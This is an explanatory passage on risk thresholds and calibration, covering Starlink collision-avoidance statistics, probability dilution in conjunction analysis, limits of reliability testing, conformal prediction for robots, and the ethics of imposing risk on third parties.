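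SpaceX reports to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) twice a year how many manoeuvres its satellites make. SpaceX (2026), filed on 1 July, gives 65,137 manoeuvres by first-generation satellites and 142,015 by second-generation ones in the six months to May 2026, or 207,152 in all. The two previous totals come from press accounts of earlier filings. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 59,414 and 84,990 for the two generations in the six months to May 2025, or 144,404 in all. Altagrove's *SpaceX*, a reprint of a trade article, gives 148,696 for the following half-year.

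| Six months to | Trigger | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,219 |
| May 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 6,873 |
| November 2024 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 3 in 10 million | 207,152 |

At the current trigger, a satellite stays on course only if its estimated chance of avoiding a collision is at least 99.99997%.

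Between May 2022 and May 2026 the half-yearly count of manoeuvres rose thirtyfold, but the trigger also became 33 times stricter and the fleet grew. SpaceX said the 2,219 manoeuvres in the earliest row reflected its own standard more than the danger, according to Space Intel Report. De Selding likewise warns in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that the lower trigger makes it hard to draw conclusions about conditions in orbit.

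The apparent jump in manoeuvres after November 2024 may also reflect a difference in which satellites were counted. SpaceX put the average for the half-year to November 2024 at about 35 manoeuvres per satellite per year. With 50,666 manoeuvres in those six months, that implies about 2,900 satellites. Starlink had about 7,000 in orbit, so the 50,666 may cover only second-generation satellites. If so, the like-for-like increase in the next half-year was 68%, from 50,666 to 84,990, rather than nearly threefold.

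The latest rise is easier to interpret because the trigger stayed the same. Manoeuvres increased by 39% from one half-year to the next, while the fleet grew from just over 9,000 satellites to just over 10,000. More traffic probably explains part of the gap between the two increases. SpaceX also planned to lower 4,400 satellites from 550 km to 480 km during 2026, which would have changed which objects they passed on the way. Its satellites also move when an object will pass too close, whatever the computed probability, and SpaceX does not publish the distances it uses. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell criticised the earlier 1-in-100,000 trigger in Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*, asking what it meant in terms of distance.

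A single source of debris can also increase the number of manoeuvres. Debris from a Russian anti-satellite weapon test in November 2021 caused over 1,700 of the 6,873 manoeuvres in the half-year to May 2022. In the latest half-year, the ten objects that caused the most manoeuvres accounted for only 6.5% of the total.

Few of these manoeuvres averted a near-collision. If the collision probability before each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had been 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented an expected 0.06 collisions. SpaceX doesn't publish the average probability, but if it had been 1 in 100,000, the expected number prevented would have been about two.

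### The risk that remains

Preventing collisions and having few left to expect are different achievements. An upper estimate of the fleet's residual risk has four parts:

Expected collisions ≤ (encounters left alone × trigger) + (manoeuvres × risk left after each) + (risk in cases where a manoeuvre failed or never happened) + (risk from objects that nobody had predicted)

SpaceX does not publish how many encounters it leaves alone. The FCC asks how many close approaches SpaceX identified and how many it acted on, but the 2026 report gives only the second number. A million encounters below the trigger would add at most 0.3 expected collisions. Ten million would add at most 3, which is too loose a bound to be useful. If their average probability were 1 in 100 million, they would actually add only 0.1. To narrow the bound, SpaceX would have to publish how many encounters fell into each range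 of probability, for example between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, is more concerned about the collision risk that remains after each manoeuvre. In Pultarova (2026), *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, he estimates this risk at about one in a million and expects Starlink to have made a million manoeuvres in total as early as June 2027. If the risks are independent, a million manoeuvres carry a 63% chance of at least one collision.

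But Lewis's figure looks too high for the current trigger. A satellite that moves because its risk is 4 in 10 million should not end up with a risk of 10 in 10 million. If every manoeuvre leaves a risk of at most 3 in 10 million, the chance of a collision over a million manoeuvres is at most 26%. SpaceX doesn't state what level its satellites aim for, so neither figure is certain. Both support his broader point that a negligible risk per manoeuvre is no longer negligible over a million manoeuvres.

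SpaceX reports that the system failed to reduce a risk as intended 22 times in the latest half-year. In 19 of those cases, the predictions for the other object were late, inconsistent or inaccurate. The other three resulted from a temporary outage at Space-Track.org. Five of the 19 involved the same poorly tracked object with long booms, so the failures were not independent. Calculating the bound would also require the collision probabilities for the 22 cases, which the report does not give.

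Newly launched satellites contribute to the last part of the sum. Routine tracking starts a day to several weeks after the required launch screening ends, and in that gap other operators may not know where a satellite is. The whole calculation also depends on the computed probabilities, which poor tracking data can make too low.

### Why NASA starts from a satellite's lifetime

Space Intel Report attributes the 1-in-10,000 standard to NASA. In *Determining Appropriate Risk Remediation Thresholds from Empirical Conjunction Data*, written for NASA's collision-risk programme, Hall (2019) uses records of actual close approaches to estimate how the risk accumulates over a satellite's remaining life, then looks for a manoeuvre threshold that keeps the total acceptable. That threshold depends on how long the satellite will stay in orbit, since a longer stay brings more encounters, and on its size,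 since a larger satellite is easier to hit. It also depends on how far ahead the operator must commit to a manoeuvre.

The calculation covers one mission. A 0.1% chance of a collision over a satellite's life may be acceptable to an agency with a single spacecraft, but a company with 10,000 such satellites should expect 10 collisions. So Starlink has good reason to use a stricter trigger than a typical science mission.

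The severity of a collision also matters, because debris endangers other satellites. NASA advises operators to consider how much debris a collision would produce when they can deal with only one of several simultaneous encounters. A collision that shatters a large object does far more lasting damage to an orbit than one that releases a few trackable pieces.

Operators usually start monitoring an encounter at a collision probability well below the one at which they act. Satcat's *Risk Level Config*, the manual for a commercial tracking service, recommends settings based on NASA practice. Under these settings, an encounter is high risk at a probability of 1 in 10,000 or a miss distance of 1 km or less, and elevated risk at 1 in 10 million or a miss distance of 5 km or less. Starlink satellites maneuver for many encounters that these settings would rate only as elevated.

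### What a stricter trigger costs

Each time the trigger is lowered, the added manoeuvres each remove less risk. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has 2,000 encounters with an average collision probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 10,000 with 3 × 10⁻⁵, 50,000 with 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 250,000 with 3 × 10⁻⁷, and that, for simplicity, each manoeuvre removes the whole risk of its encounter.

| Trigger | Manoeuvres | Expected collisions left | Extra manoeuvres per extra collision avoided |
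|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 0 | 1.125 | |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.525 | 3,333 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 0.225 | 33,333 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 62,000 | 0.075 | 333,333 |

The break-even trigger is the cost of a manoeuvre divided by the cost of a collision. A trigger of 1 in 10,000 makes sense if a collision is as bad as 10,000 manoeuvres, and Starlink's trigger of about 1 in 3.3 million makes sense if a collision is as bad as 3.3 million manoeuvres. Starlink satellites make about 36 to 46 manoeuvres a year and last about five years, so each makes roughly 200. If those 200 used up 1% of a satellite's value, Starlink's trigger would be break-even if one collision were as bad as losing about 170 satellites. That may be reasonable, because debris from a collision could threaten the rest of the fleet.

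Bela notes in the *South China Morning Post* that manoeuvres use fuel and shorten a satellite's life. A satellite may also provide less service while it moves. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that predictions are so uncertain that satellites are often "dodging ghosts". In some encounters, a Starlink satellite can fold its solar panel edge-on to the approaching object instead of manoeuvring, which SpaceX says cuts the chance of a collision by a factor of four to ten.

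Manoeuvres also make a satellite's position harder for others to predict. Starlink made about 1,140 a day in the latest half-year, and each can move a satellite off the path that other operators had planned around. If both operators in an encounter move their satellites without coordinating, the satellites may move towards each other. SpaceX therefore often agrees with the operator of a satellite crossing Starlink's orbits that the operator will move its satellite well before the encounter, and that Starlink will handle any risk that remains shortly before it. This also gives them two chances to avoid a collision.

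### What other experts and operators want

SpaceX says that its trigger is unusually cautious and that much of the remaining danger comes from others. In its 2026 report, it complains that some operators share no position data and others publish impossible paths, and it says Chinese and Russian operators often share neither positions nor contact details. SpaceX wants the FCC to require the same reports from every operator. It has a commercial interest in burdening its rivals, but nobody can compare fleets without such data. Bela reports that the Chinese and American sides each complain about the danger from the other's constellations.

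Sgobba wants companies to tell regulators, before getting a licence, how many manoeuvres a constellation will need each year and whether its satellites carry enough fuel for them. He wants this because the number of possible pairs of satellites grows with the square of the number of satellites. The total number of working satellites rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to 16,000 in 2026, which multiplied the possible pairs by about 2.6, although most pairs never come close to each other.

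Lewis favors keeping constellations in separate orbits, which would reduce encounters between their satellites without requiring any satellite to maneuver more often. But he concedes that the first company to reach an altitude could keep everyone else out.

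## How far can the estimated probability be trusted?

A Starlink satellite stays on course when its computed collision probability is below 3 in 10 million, but nobody has observed enough collisions to check whether satellites in such encounters collide that rarely. Most thresholds share this weakness. The planner compares them with a probability calculated from a model, which is the share of simulated or imagined cases that end in failure. That share may differ from the share of real cases that fail, which is what the operator cares about.

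A planner is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that plans given a 95% chance of success succeed about 95% of the time. An operator can check this at moderate thresholds by keeping records of outcomes. If a calibrated planner gives each of 100 independent plans a 95% chance of success, ten or more will fail less than 3% of the time, so ten failures would be a good reason to distrust a planner's estimates. For a failure probability of 3 in 10 million, collecting enough records would take far too long.

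### What the model leaves out

The Mars landing estimates of 97% and 99% left out software errors and workmanship errors, such as a badly packed parachute. Knocke and colleagues put the uncertainty in the figures for each type of terrain at about ±2%, but that included only the variation between sets of simulations.

The team did allow for errors in some of its models. It assumed that the air density could be 2.5% off and the winds off by a factor of two, and it added allowances for errors in the map and for how far the lander might roll. These margins made the landing ellipse 11 km longer and 5 km wider. The team calculated the chance of success with and without them and reported the lower figure. But a late change to one model had a larger effect than all the margins together. When the team updated its atmospheric model after a dust storm in December 2003, the spread due to air density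 alone grew from 38 km to 59 km.

Both rovers landed within their limits, but two successes are weak evidence for a 97% success rate. A system that worked only 22% of the time would succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time.

Errors outside the model matter more as the stated risk gets smaller. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the risk into two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(failure | model flawed) × P(model flawed)

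If Spirit had a 5% chance of a fatal fault that the simulations left out, its estimated chance of success would fall from 97% to 92%. Suppose a model puts a plan's risk of failure at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed and the risk is actually 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the computed figure, and more careful arithmetic inside the model would hardly change it.

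### What a clean test record can show

Tests have the advantage that they count failures from every cause, including causes that nobody modelled. Suppose n independent trials all succeed. The largest failure probability p that would still give such a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Success rate to demonstrate | Flawless trials needed for 95% confidence |
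|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

If one trial fails, the number of trials the operator needs to support 95% success rises from 59 to 93. The trials also have to resemble real use, because 59 flawless drives in dry weather don't show how the vehicle will perform in snow.

The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying around the clock. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates for software. They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several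 versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, and checking that assumption would take as much testing as the shortcut saves.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should expect only an even chance of another t hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as a careful development process, could close a gap of many orders of magnitude.

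Road vehicles have a less extreme target, but it is still hard to show that they meet it. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

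One reply is to cautiously use evidence from before the tests. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution over the failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements about the prior, and uses the distribution consistent with them that gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies it to road testing.

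In a simple version, an engineer has prior confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε and wants to show that it is at most p, a looser bound. The worst prior puts the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After n flawless trials, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

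With p = 0.1%, ε = 0.01% and θ = 90%, about 830 flawless trials give 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. With θ = 50%, about 3,270 trials are needed, slightly more than with no prior. The reduction depends on the 90% figure, so the engineer has to support it with separate evidence.

Developers can also keep counting failures after release. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than their human benchmark. Waymo has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the miles cover several software versions. The distance is also still too short to compare death rates. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths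 over 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of a lower death rate.

Starlink has the same difficulty on a larger scale. If none of its 207,152 manoeuvres in the half-year to May 2026 ended in a collision, the rule of three puts the risk per manoeuvre at no more than about 1 in 69,000. Supporting a limit of 3 in 10 million would take 10 million encounters without a collision. Satellite operators therefore have to rely on the computed probability.

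### When worse tracking looks safer

Suppose two objects will pass each other, and a collision happens if their centres come within a combined radius R. Tracking data give an estimated miss distance D with a standard deviation S in each direction. If S is much larger than R, the usual collision probability is approximately

P ≈ (R² / 2S²) × e^(−D² / 2S²)

As S grows from a small value, P rises because a hit becomes compatible with the data. Beyond S = D/√2, P falls because the probability spreads over such a large area that little of it lies on the target. Engineers call this decrease "probability dilution".

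The table uses R = 10 m and D = 200 m. The last column instead assumes that the objects are heading for a direct hit and that tracking errors scatter the estimate. It gives the chance that the computed probability would still exceed a trigger T of 1 in 10,000. Morris, Hejduk and Newman give an approximation for this chance in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*. When the errors are equal in both directions, it is 1 − 2TS²/R², or zero if that is negative.

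| Uncertainty S | Computed collision probability | Chance of detecting a real direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 150,000 | 99.5% |
| 100 m | 1 in 1,500 | 98% |
| 141 m | 1 in 1,100 | 96% |
| 500 m | 1 in 5,400 | 50% |
| 1 km | 1 in 20,000 | 0% |
| 5 km | 1 in 500,000 | 0% |

The low probability reflects good evidence that the objects will miss when the uncertainty is 50 m, but only a lack of knowledge when it is 5 km. An operator who sees only the probability would stay on course in both cases. Once S exceeds 707 m in this example, no tracking result could trigger a manoeuvre, even one whose best estimate was a direct hit.

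With Starlink's much lower trigger of 3 in 10 million, the same calculation can still prompt a manoeuvre until S reaches about 13 km, so one benefit of Starlink's many manoeuvres is protection against poor tracking.

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017; journal version 2019) treats dilution as a symptom of a wider problem. When the ratio of the uncertainty to the combined size of the objects is ten, the calculation gives at least a 99.5% chance of safety, whether or not the objects will collide. The paper reports that ratios above ten are the norm. At the time, NASA's collision-risk team classed an encounter as high risk if the calculated collision probability was above 4.4 in 10,000. With that threshold, the chance of flagging a real head-on collision is 91% when the ratio is 10, 65% when it is 20, and zero when it is above about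 34.

They trace the problem to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. If a tumbling satellite on a collision course fires a badly controlled thruster, the random push makes a collision less likely, and a stronger push helps more. But recalculating the same orbits from worse data doesn't move the satellite, so it doesn't make a collision less likely.

The false confidence theorem applies to nearly any continuous probability distribution inferred from data. For any level of belief short of certainty, such as 99%, and any frequency short of always, such as 99.9% of the time, there is some false statement to which the method will give at least that much belief at least that often. The proof takes a region around the true value so small that almost all of the probability lies outside it. The method therefore gives a high probability to the false statement that the true value lies outside the region.

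Every problem has such a statement, but it often doesn't matter. A surveyor isn't harmed by assigning a high probability to the false statement that a hill's height is not within a micrometre of its true value. When two satellites are on course to collide, the false statement is "the satellites will miss", and it can receive a high probability because collision occupies only a small region of a large uncertainty. Whether the theorem matters for a plan depends on whether the plan's failure occupies a similarly small region.

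As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose that the operator draw an uncertainty ellipsoid around each object and maneuver if the two ellipsoids overlap. If the ellipsoids contain the true positions at a known rate, this rule caps the share of real collisions that the operator misses, however bad the tracking is.

### The statisticians' reply and NASA's

Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, see no paradox in dilution. The objects will either collide or not, so the true probability is 1 or 0. The computed probability is an estimate that moves towards one of those values as the data improve, and odd behaviour is to be expected when the data are poor.

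They find that the estimated probability is biased downwards. Measurement errors push the apparent position away from the target more often than towards it, so the estimated miss distance tends to be too large. In one test case, the formula gave a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for the true position, but about a quarter of the estimates from simulated tracking data were below 1 in 10,000. They prefer to estimate the miss distance, with a confidence interval, and to test whether that distance is below a safe level.

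*Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 76,225 NASA encounter records, using the data closest to 12 hours before each pass. The real errors were often far larger in one direction than the other, while those in the table are equal in both. The paper also shows that the collision probability is always lower than the significance probability from its test, so an operator can't use the same trigger, such as 1 in 10,000, for both.

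NASA's collision-risk programme accepted that dilution exists and decided not to act on it. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the situation to two cars somewhere in a large car park, which are probably not side by side, but only because most pairs of cars aren't. They argue that a manoeuvre needs positive evidence of danger, because it can go wrong and interrupts the mission. A low probability from poor data is not such evidence, so they think the satellite should stay on course.

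They support this with a comparison of three rules on about 11,000 past encounters of 12 NASA spacecraft. The table counts the encounters with diluted probabilities that would have called for action.

| Rule | Deciding 3 days ahead | 2 days ahead | 1 day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual probability above 1 in 10,000 | 59 | 48 | 33 |
| Highest probability at any smaller uncertainty above 1 in 10,000 | 111 | 95 | 75 |
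| 95% uncertainty ellipse touches the collision zone | 378 | 364 | 335 |

The ellipse rule multiplies the number of manoeuvres by six to ten. Hejduk and colleagues add that operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which makes up about 95% of the objects that could destroy a satellite. They argue that it is consistent to treat an ambiguous encounter the same way. The workload figures are persuasive, but the comparison with debris is less so. Operators accept untrackable debris because they have no way to avoid it, whereas in an ambiguous encounter they can at least ask for more tracking.

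Morris and colleagues later estimated what share of real collisions the usual rule would catch. They averaged the detection formula over encounters from 2021 to 2024, with decisions made one day ahead and a trigger of 1 in 10,000. The rule would catch 71% of real collisions with tracked objects for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and only 39% for the Fermi telescope. The more familiar calculation, which adds up the computed collision probabilities, overstates the benefit, suggesting that the rule removes 91% of Terra's risk.

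They explain the gap by interpreting the estimated probability as a degree of belief. The standard formula implicitly assumes that every miss vector was equally likely before the tracking data arrived. That may be a fair description of ignorance, but nobody has shown that real encounters are distributed that way. Summing the probabilities over thousands of encounters, as in the bounds for a whole fleet, therefore doesn't necessarily give the long-run number of collisions.

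An operator can instead use a test with a known detection rate. The test assumes a direct hit, and the operator stays on course only if the data would be very surprising under that assumption. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the test would catch 99.99% of collisions, but a preliminary NASA analysis found that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. A cut-off of 10% would catch 90%, well above the current averages. Morris and colleagues think a fixed detection rate could be worth the extra manoeuvres, especially for large constellations that steer themselves.

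NASA still uses the collision probability as the measure for its requirements, according to its *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024). Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, object that many proposed replacements do not go beyond theory.

### Why the chosen plan looks safer than it is

Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the plan that a planner picks is usually too favourable. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is unbiased but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, but the option chosen is still worth 0.

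The same thing happens with risk. Suppose every candidate plan has a true failure probability of 2%, the limit is 1%, and the planner tests each candidate in 200 simulated runs. A plan passes if it fails in at most two of them.

| Number of candidate plans | Chance that at least one passes the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | almost 100% |

With 100 independently simulated candidates, there is an 83% chance that at least one has no failures in simulation, and the planner will report that plan's risk as zero. A more powerful search makes this worse because it examines more plans and is more likely to find one that avoided failure by luck. The same effect probably affected Particle Control, the sampling method that exceeded its 1% limit.

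Smith and Winkler correct for the selection effect by treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and pulling it towards what the decision-maker expected beforehand. If past experience suggests a 2% risk and deserves as much weight as 200 runs, a plan with no failures in 200 runs gets an estimate of 1%. A planner can also run fresh simulations of the chosen plan alone, which gives an estimate free of the selection effect unless the planner keeps drawing new candidates until one passes this second test too. Neither method corrects errors that all the simulations share.

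### How a robot can know when to ask

A decision rule designed for a particular error rate may not achieve it. Before OSIRIS-REx left for Bennu, Mashiku and Carpenter simulated 500 encounters with a small moon that the asteroid might have had (*A collision avoidance strategy for a potential natural satellite*). In one case, they aimed to miss 1% of collisions and raise false alarms in 20% of harmless passes. The rule missed 2 of the 19 simulated collisions, or 10.5%, and raised false alarms in 47% of the harmless passes. Nineteen collisions is a small sample, but if the true miss rate were 1%, two or more misses would occur only 1.5% of the time.

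Conformal prediction sets the decision rule from errors observed on known cases, so the rule can meet a target error rate even when the model's own probabilities are wrong. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo, where a language model chooses the robot's next action and the robot asks a person when the choice is too uncertain. For example, if someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, the robot should either pick the plastic one or ask.

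For a target of 85%, the method works like this:

1. The designers collect example situations, say 400, and label the correct action in each.
2. For each situation, the language model writes a short list of possible actions as multiple-choice options and gives each a probability. One option is always that none of the others is right.
3. The designers score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
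4. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341 as the cut-off q.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks for help.

Suppose q is 0.7, so the robot keeps options the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50%, the metal bowl 35% and every other option less than 30%, the robot keeps both bowls as options and asks which one to use.

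If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85%, and in those cases the correct option stays on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. An overconfident model produces higher scores and a looser cut-off, so it asks more questions but still meets the target.

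Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in a simulation with objects on a table, on a real robot arm and on a mobile robot in a kitchen. The instructions were ambiguous about places, numbers or people's preferences. KnowNo met the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. One of those methods added options to the list, most likely first, until their total probability reached the target, which works only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

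The guarantee covers the choice of action. It assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the action. If the arm succeeds in 90% of its movements, an 85% chance of a correct choice gives about a 77% chance of success. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues score whole sequences by their worst step, so the target applies to the complete plan.

The 85% is also an average over situations. A robot that is right in every easy case and in 40% of the hard ones reaches 85% if three quarters of its cases are easy. The 85% is an average over possible sets of examples too, so with one particular set of 400, the true rate will usually lie between about 81% and 89%.

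The guarantee no longer holds when new situations differ from the examples, for instance in another kitchen, with users who phrase requests differently, or after an update to the language model. The designers then need new examples. High targets require many of them. If the allowed error is ε, the robot needs at least 1/ε − 1 examples before it can use a cut-off below the highest possible score, which is 19 examples for a 95% target and 999 for 99.9%.

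### Damaged robots

In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) applied a related method, conformal risk control, to simulated robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. The robots were the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1. Once impaired, each robot made two fairly safe test moves. The planner then chose a direct route over hazards, a mixed route or a long detour, or it declined the mission.

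They compared several planners. One learned which route to choose and declined if it wasn't confident enough. Another predicted the robot's chance of success on each type of terrain and multiplied these chances along each route, so it could switch to a safer route instead of declining. The researchers used 200 robots of each type to train the planners and 100 more to set the safety margin. With a 5% target, the margin had to satisfy

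(sum of the 100 robots' error rates + 1) / 101 ≤ 5%

which allows an average error of about 4.05% on those robots. An error here means choosing a route that the robot could not reliably complete. Each robot's rate counts errors as a share of all the missions on offer, including those it declined.

| Robot and planner | Missions declined | Errors, share of all missions | Errors, share of missions attempted |
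|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, predicts terrain success | 7.7% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Go2, learns the choice | 31.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| H1, predicts terrain success | 36.4% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| H1, learns the choice | 56.6% | 4.5% | 10.4% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. Every planner met the 5% target on average, but the humanoid that learned the choice did so partly by declining more than half of its missions. It was wrong on about one in ten of the missions it accepted. An operator who wants at most 5% errors among executed plans needs a different guarantee.

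The target isn't a limit on falls either. Iqbal and Kumar counted a route as feasible if its measured success rate was at least 70%. They ran two trials on each piece of terrain, so the robot had to succeed in every trial. Two trials are weak evidence for that label, since a robot that crosses a piece of terrain 70% of the time would succeed in both trials 49% of the time.

Predictions from the two test moves ranked hazards well. For the Go2, they gave a randomly chosen successful crossing a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one 87% of the time. Trying every hazard four times did no better and caused more than 17 falls per robot. But good ranking doesn't mean the probabilities are calibrated. A model that halved every probability of success would rank the hazards equally well, but a planner that relied on those probabilities would reject routes the robot could manage.

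The guarantee doesn't cover robots with worse damage than any in the training group. On 80 such Go2 robots, errors still stayed below 5% of all missions, but the planners declined between 45% and 61% of missions, partly because a check sent unfamiliar robots to the fallback. Iqbal and Kumar don't claim that this check would detect every new kind of damage, and they haven't yet tested complete routes on physical robots.

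## What limit is justified when other people bear the risk?

The break-even formula adds up a plan's gains and losses as if they fell on the same people. Often they fall on different people, so even a perfectly calibrated failure probability isn't enough to decide whether the plan is acceptable.

Suppose a company's delivery drones spend 20,000 hours a year above a village of 400 people. The drones exactly meet SORA's limit of one death on the ground per million flight hours, so they cause 0.02 expected deaths a year. If the villagers share this risk equally, each has a 1-in-20,000 chance of being killed by a drone each year. The company delivers nothing to the village and could fly around it for an extra £100,000 a year.

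Someone who wants to maximise total welfare would compare the cost of the detour with the value of the deaths it prevents. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive values preventing one death at about £1 million. At that price the detour is worth £20,000 a year, a fifth of its cost, so on this view the drones should keep flying over the village.

Choosing the larger total benefit does not ensure that the people who bear the risk share in it. The £80,000 difference goes to the company and its customers, and the villagers would be no better off if it were £8 million. Economists often ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers, not whether they do. The usual defence is that a society that always chooses the larger total will leave most people better off over thousands of decisions, because the people under one flight path are customers on another,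 but nothing in the calculation guarantees this.

### Consent, rights and fair exchange

The company could instead ask the 400 villagers for their consent. Consent makes it acceptable for a surgeon to operate on a patient at a risk that nobody could impose on a stranger. But small children can't consent, and requiring everyone else to do so would give each person a veto. In a city of a million, the drones would never fly under that rule. A majority vote would avoid the veto, but the people who lost would still bear a risk they had refused.

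A right against imposed risk would protect the villagers without a vote. Taken strictly, it would also forbid most ordinary activities. Driving to a shop imposes some risk on pedestrians, and lighting a gas stove in a block of flats imposes some on the neighbours.

One reply is that a risk violates a right only above some probability. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doubted that a theory of natural rights could set that threshold in a principled way. A threshold for each company also lets small risks add up. If it were one in a million per year, 1,000 companies could each stay just below it while a resident's total risk came close to one in 1,000 per year. Another reply allows people to impose risks if they compensate those they harm. This works well for property damage, but someone who is killed can't receive the payment, so the company would have to pay for the risk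 in advance.

Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that we should judge a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. A vaccine that protects nearly every child but kills a few at random can be justified to every child, because it raises each child's chance of survival. This also explains why most driving is acceptable to people who benefit from roads. The drones can't be justified to the villagers in this way, because they only lower the villagers' chances of survival.

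The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made a related proposal in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, two neighbours may each drive past the other's house because both gain from being able to drive. On this view, the company would have a much better case if it delivered medicines to the village, or if the villagers' own drones crossed the customers' town on similar terms.

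Hansson's criterion is hard to apply because people can disagree about which risks and benefits belong to the same system. The company might claim that everyone gains from a growing drone industry, but a villager who never orders anything would disagree. The criterion also gives no number for Δ, but it does rule out the common practice of choosing Δ solely by weighing the villagers' risk against the customers' convenience.

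### Limits for one person and for everyone together

Some regulators set separate limits on the risk to each person and the risk to the group. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, section 450.101 of title 14, a US operator may start a launch only if all risks to the public are within set limits. In the version current in August 2026, the expected number of people killed or seriously injured among the public may be at most 0.0001 per launch, and each member of the public may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being killed or seriously injured. The same limits apply to re-entries. For people working at neighbouring launch operations, the collective limit is twice as high and the individual limit is ten times as high.

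The two quantities are related by a sum over everyone exposed:

expected casualties = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i becomes a casualty. Two invented launches show how a plan can meet one limit and break the other:

| | Over a city | Past a ranch |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 2,000,000 | 5 |
| Risk to each person | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Individual limit, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Met | Broken |
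| Expected casualties | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Collective limit, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Broken | Met |

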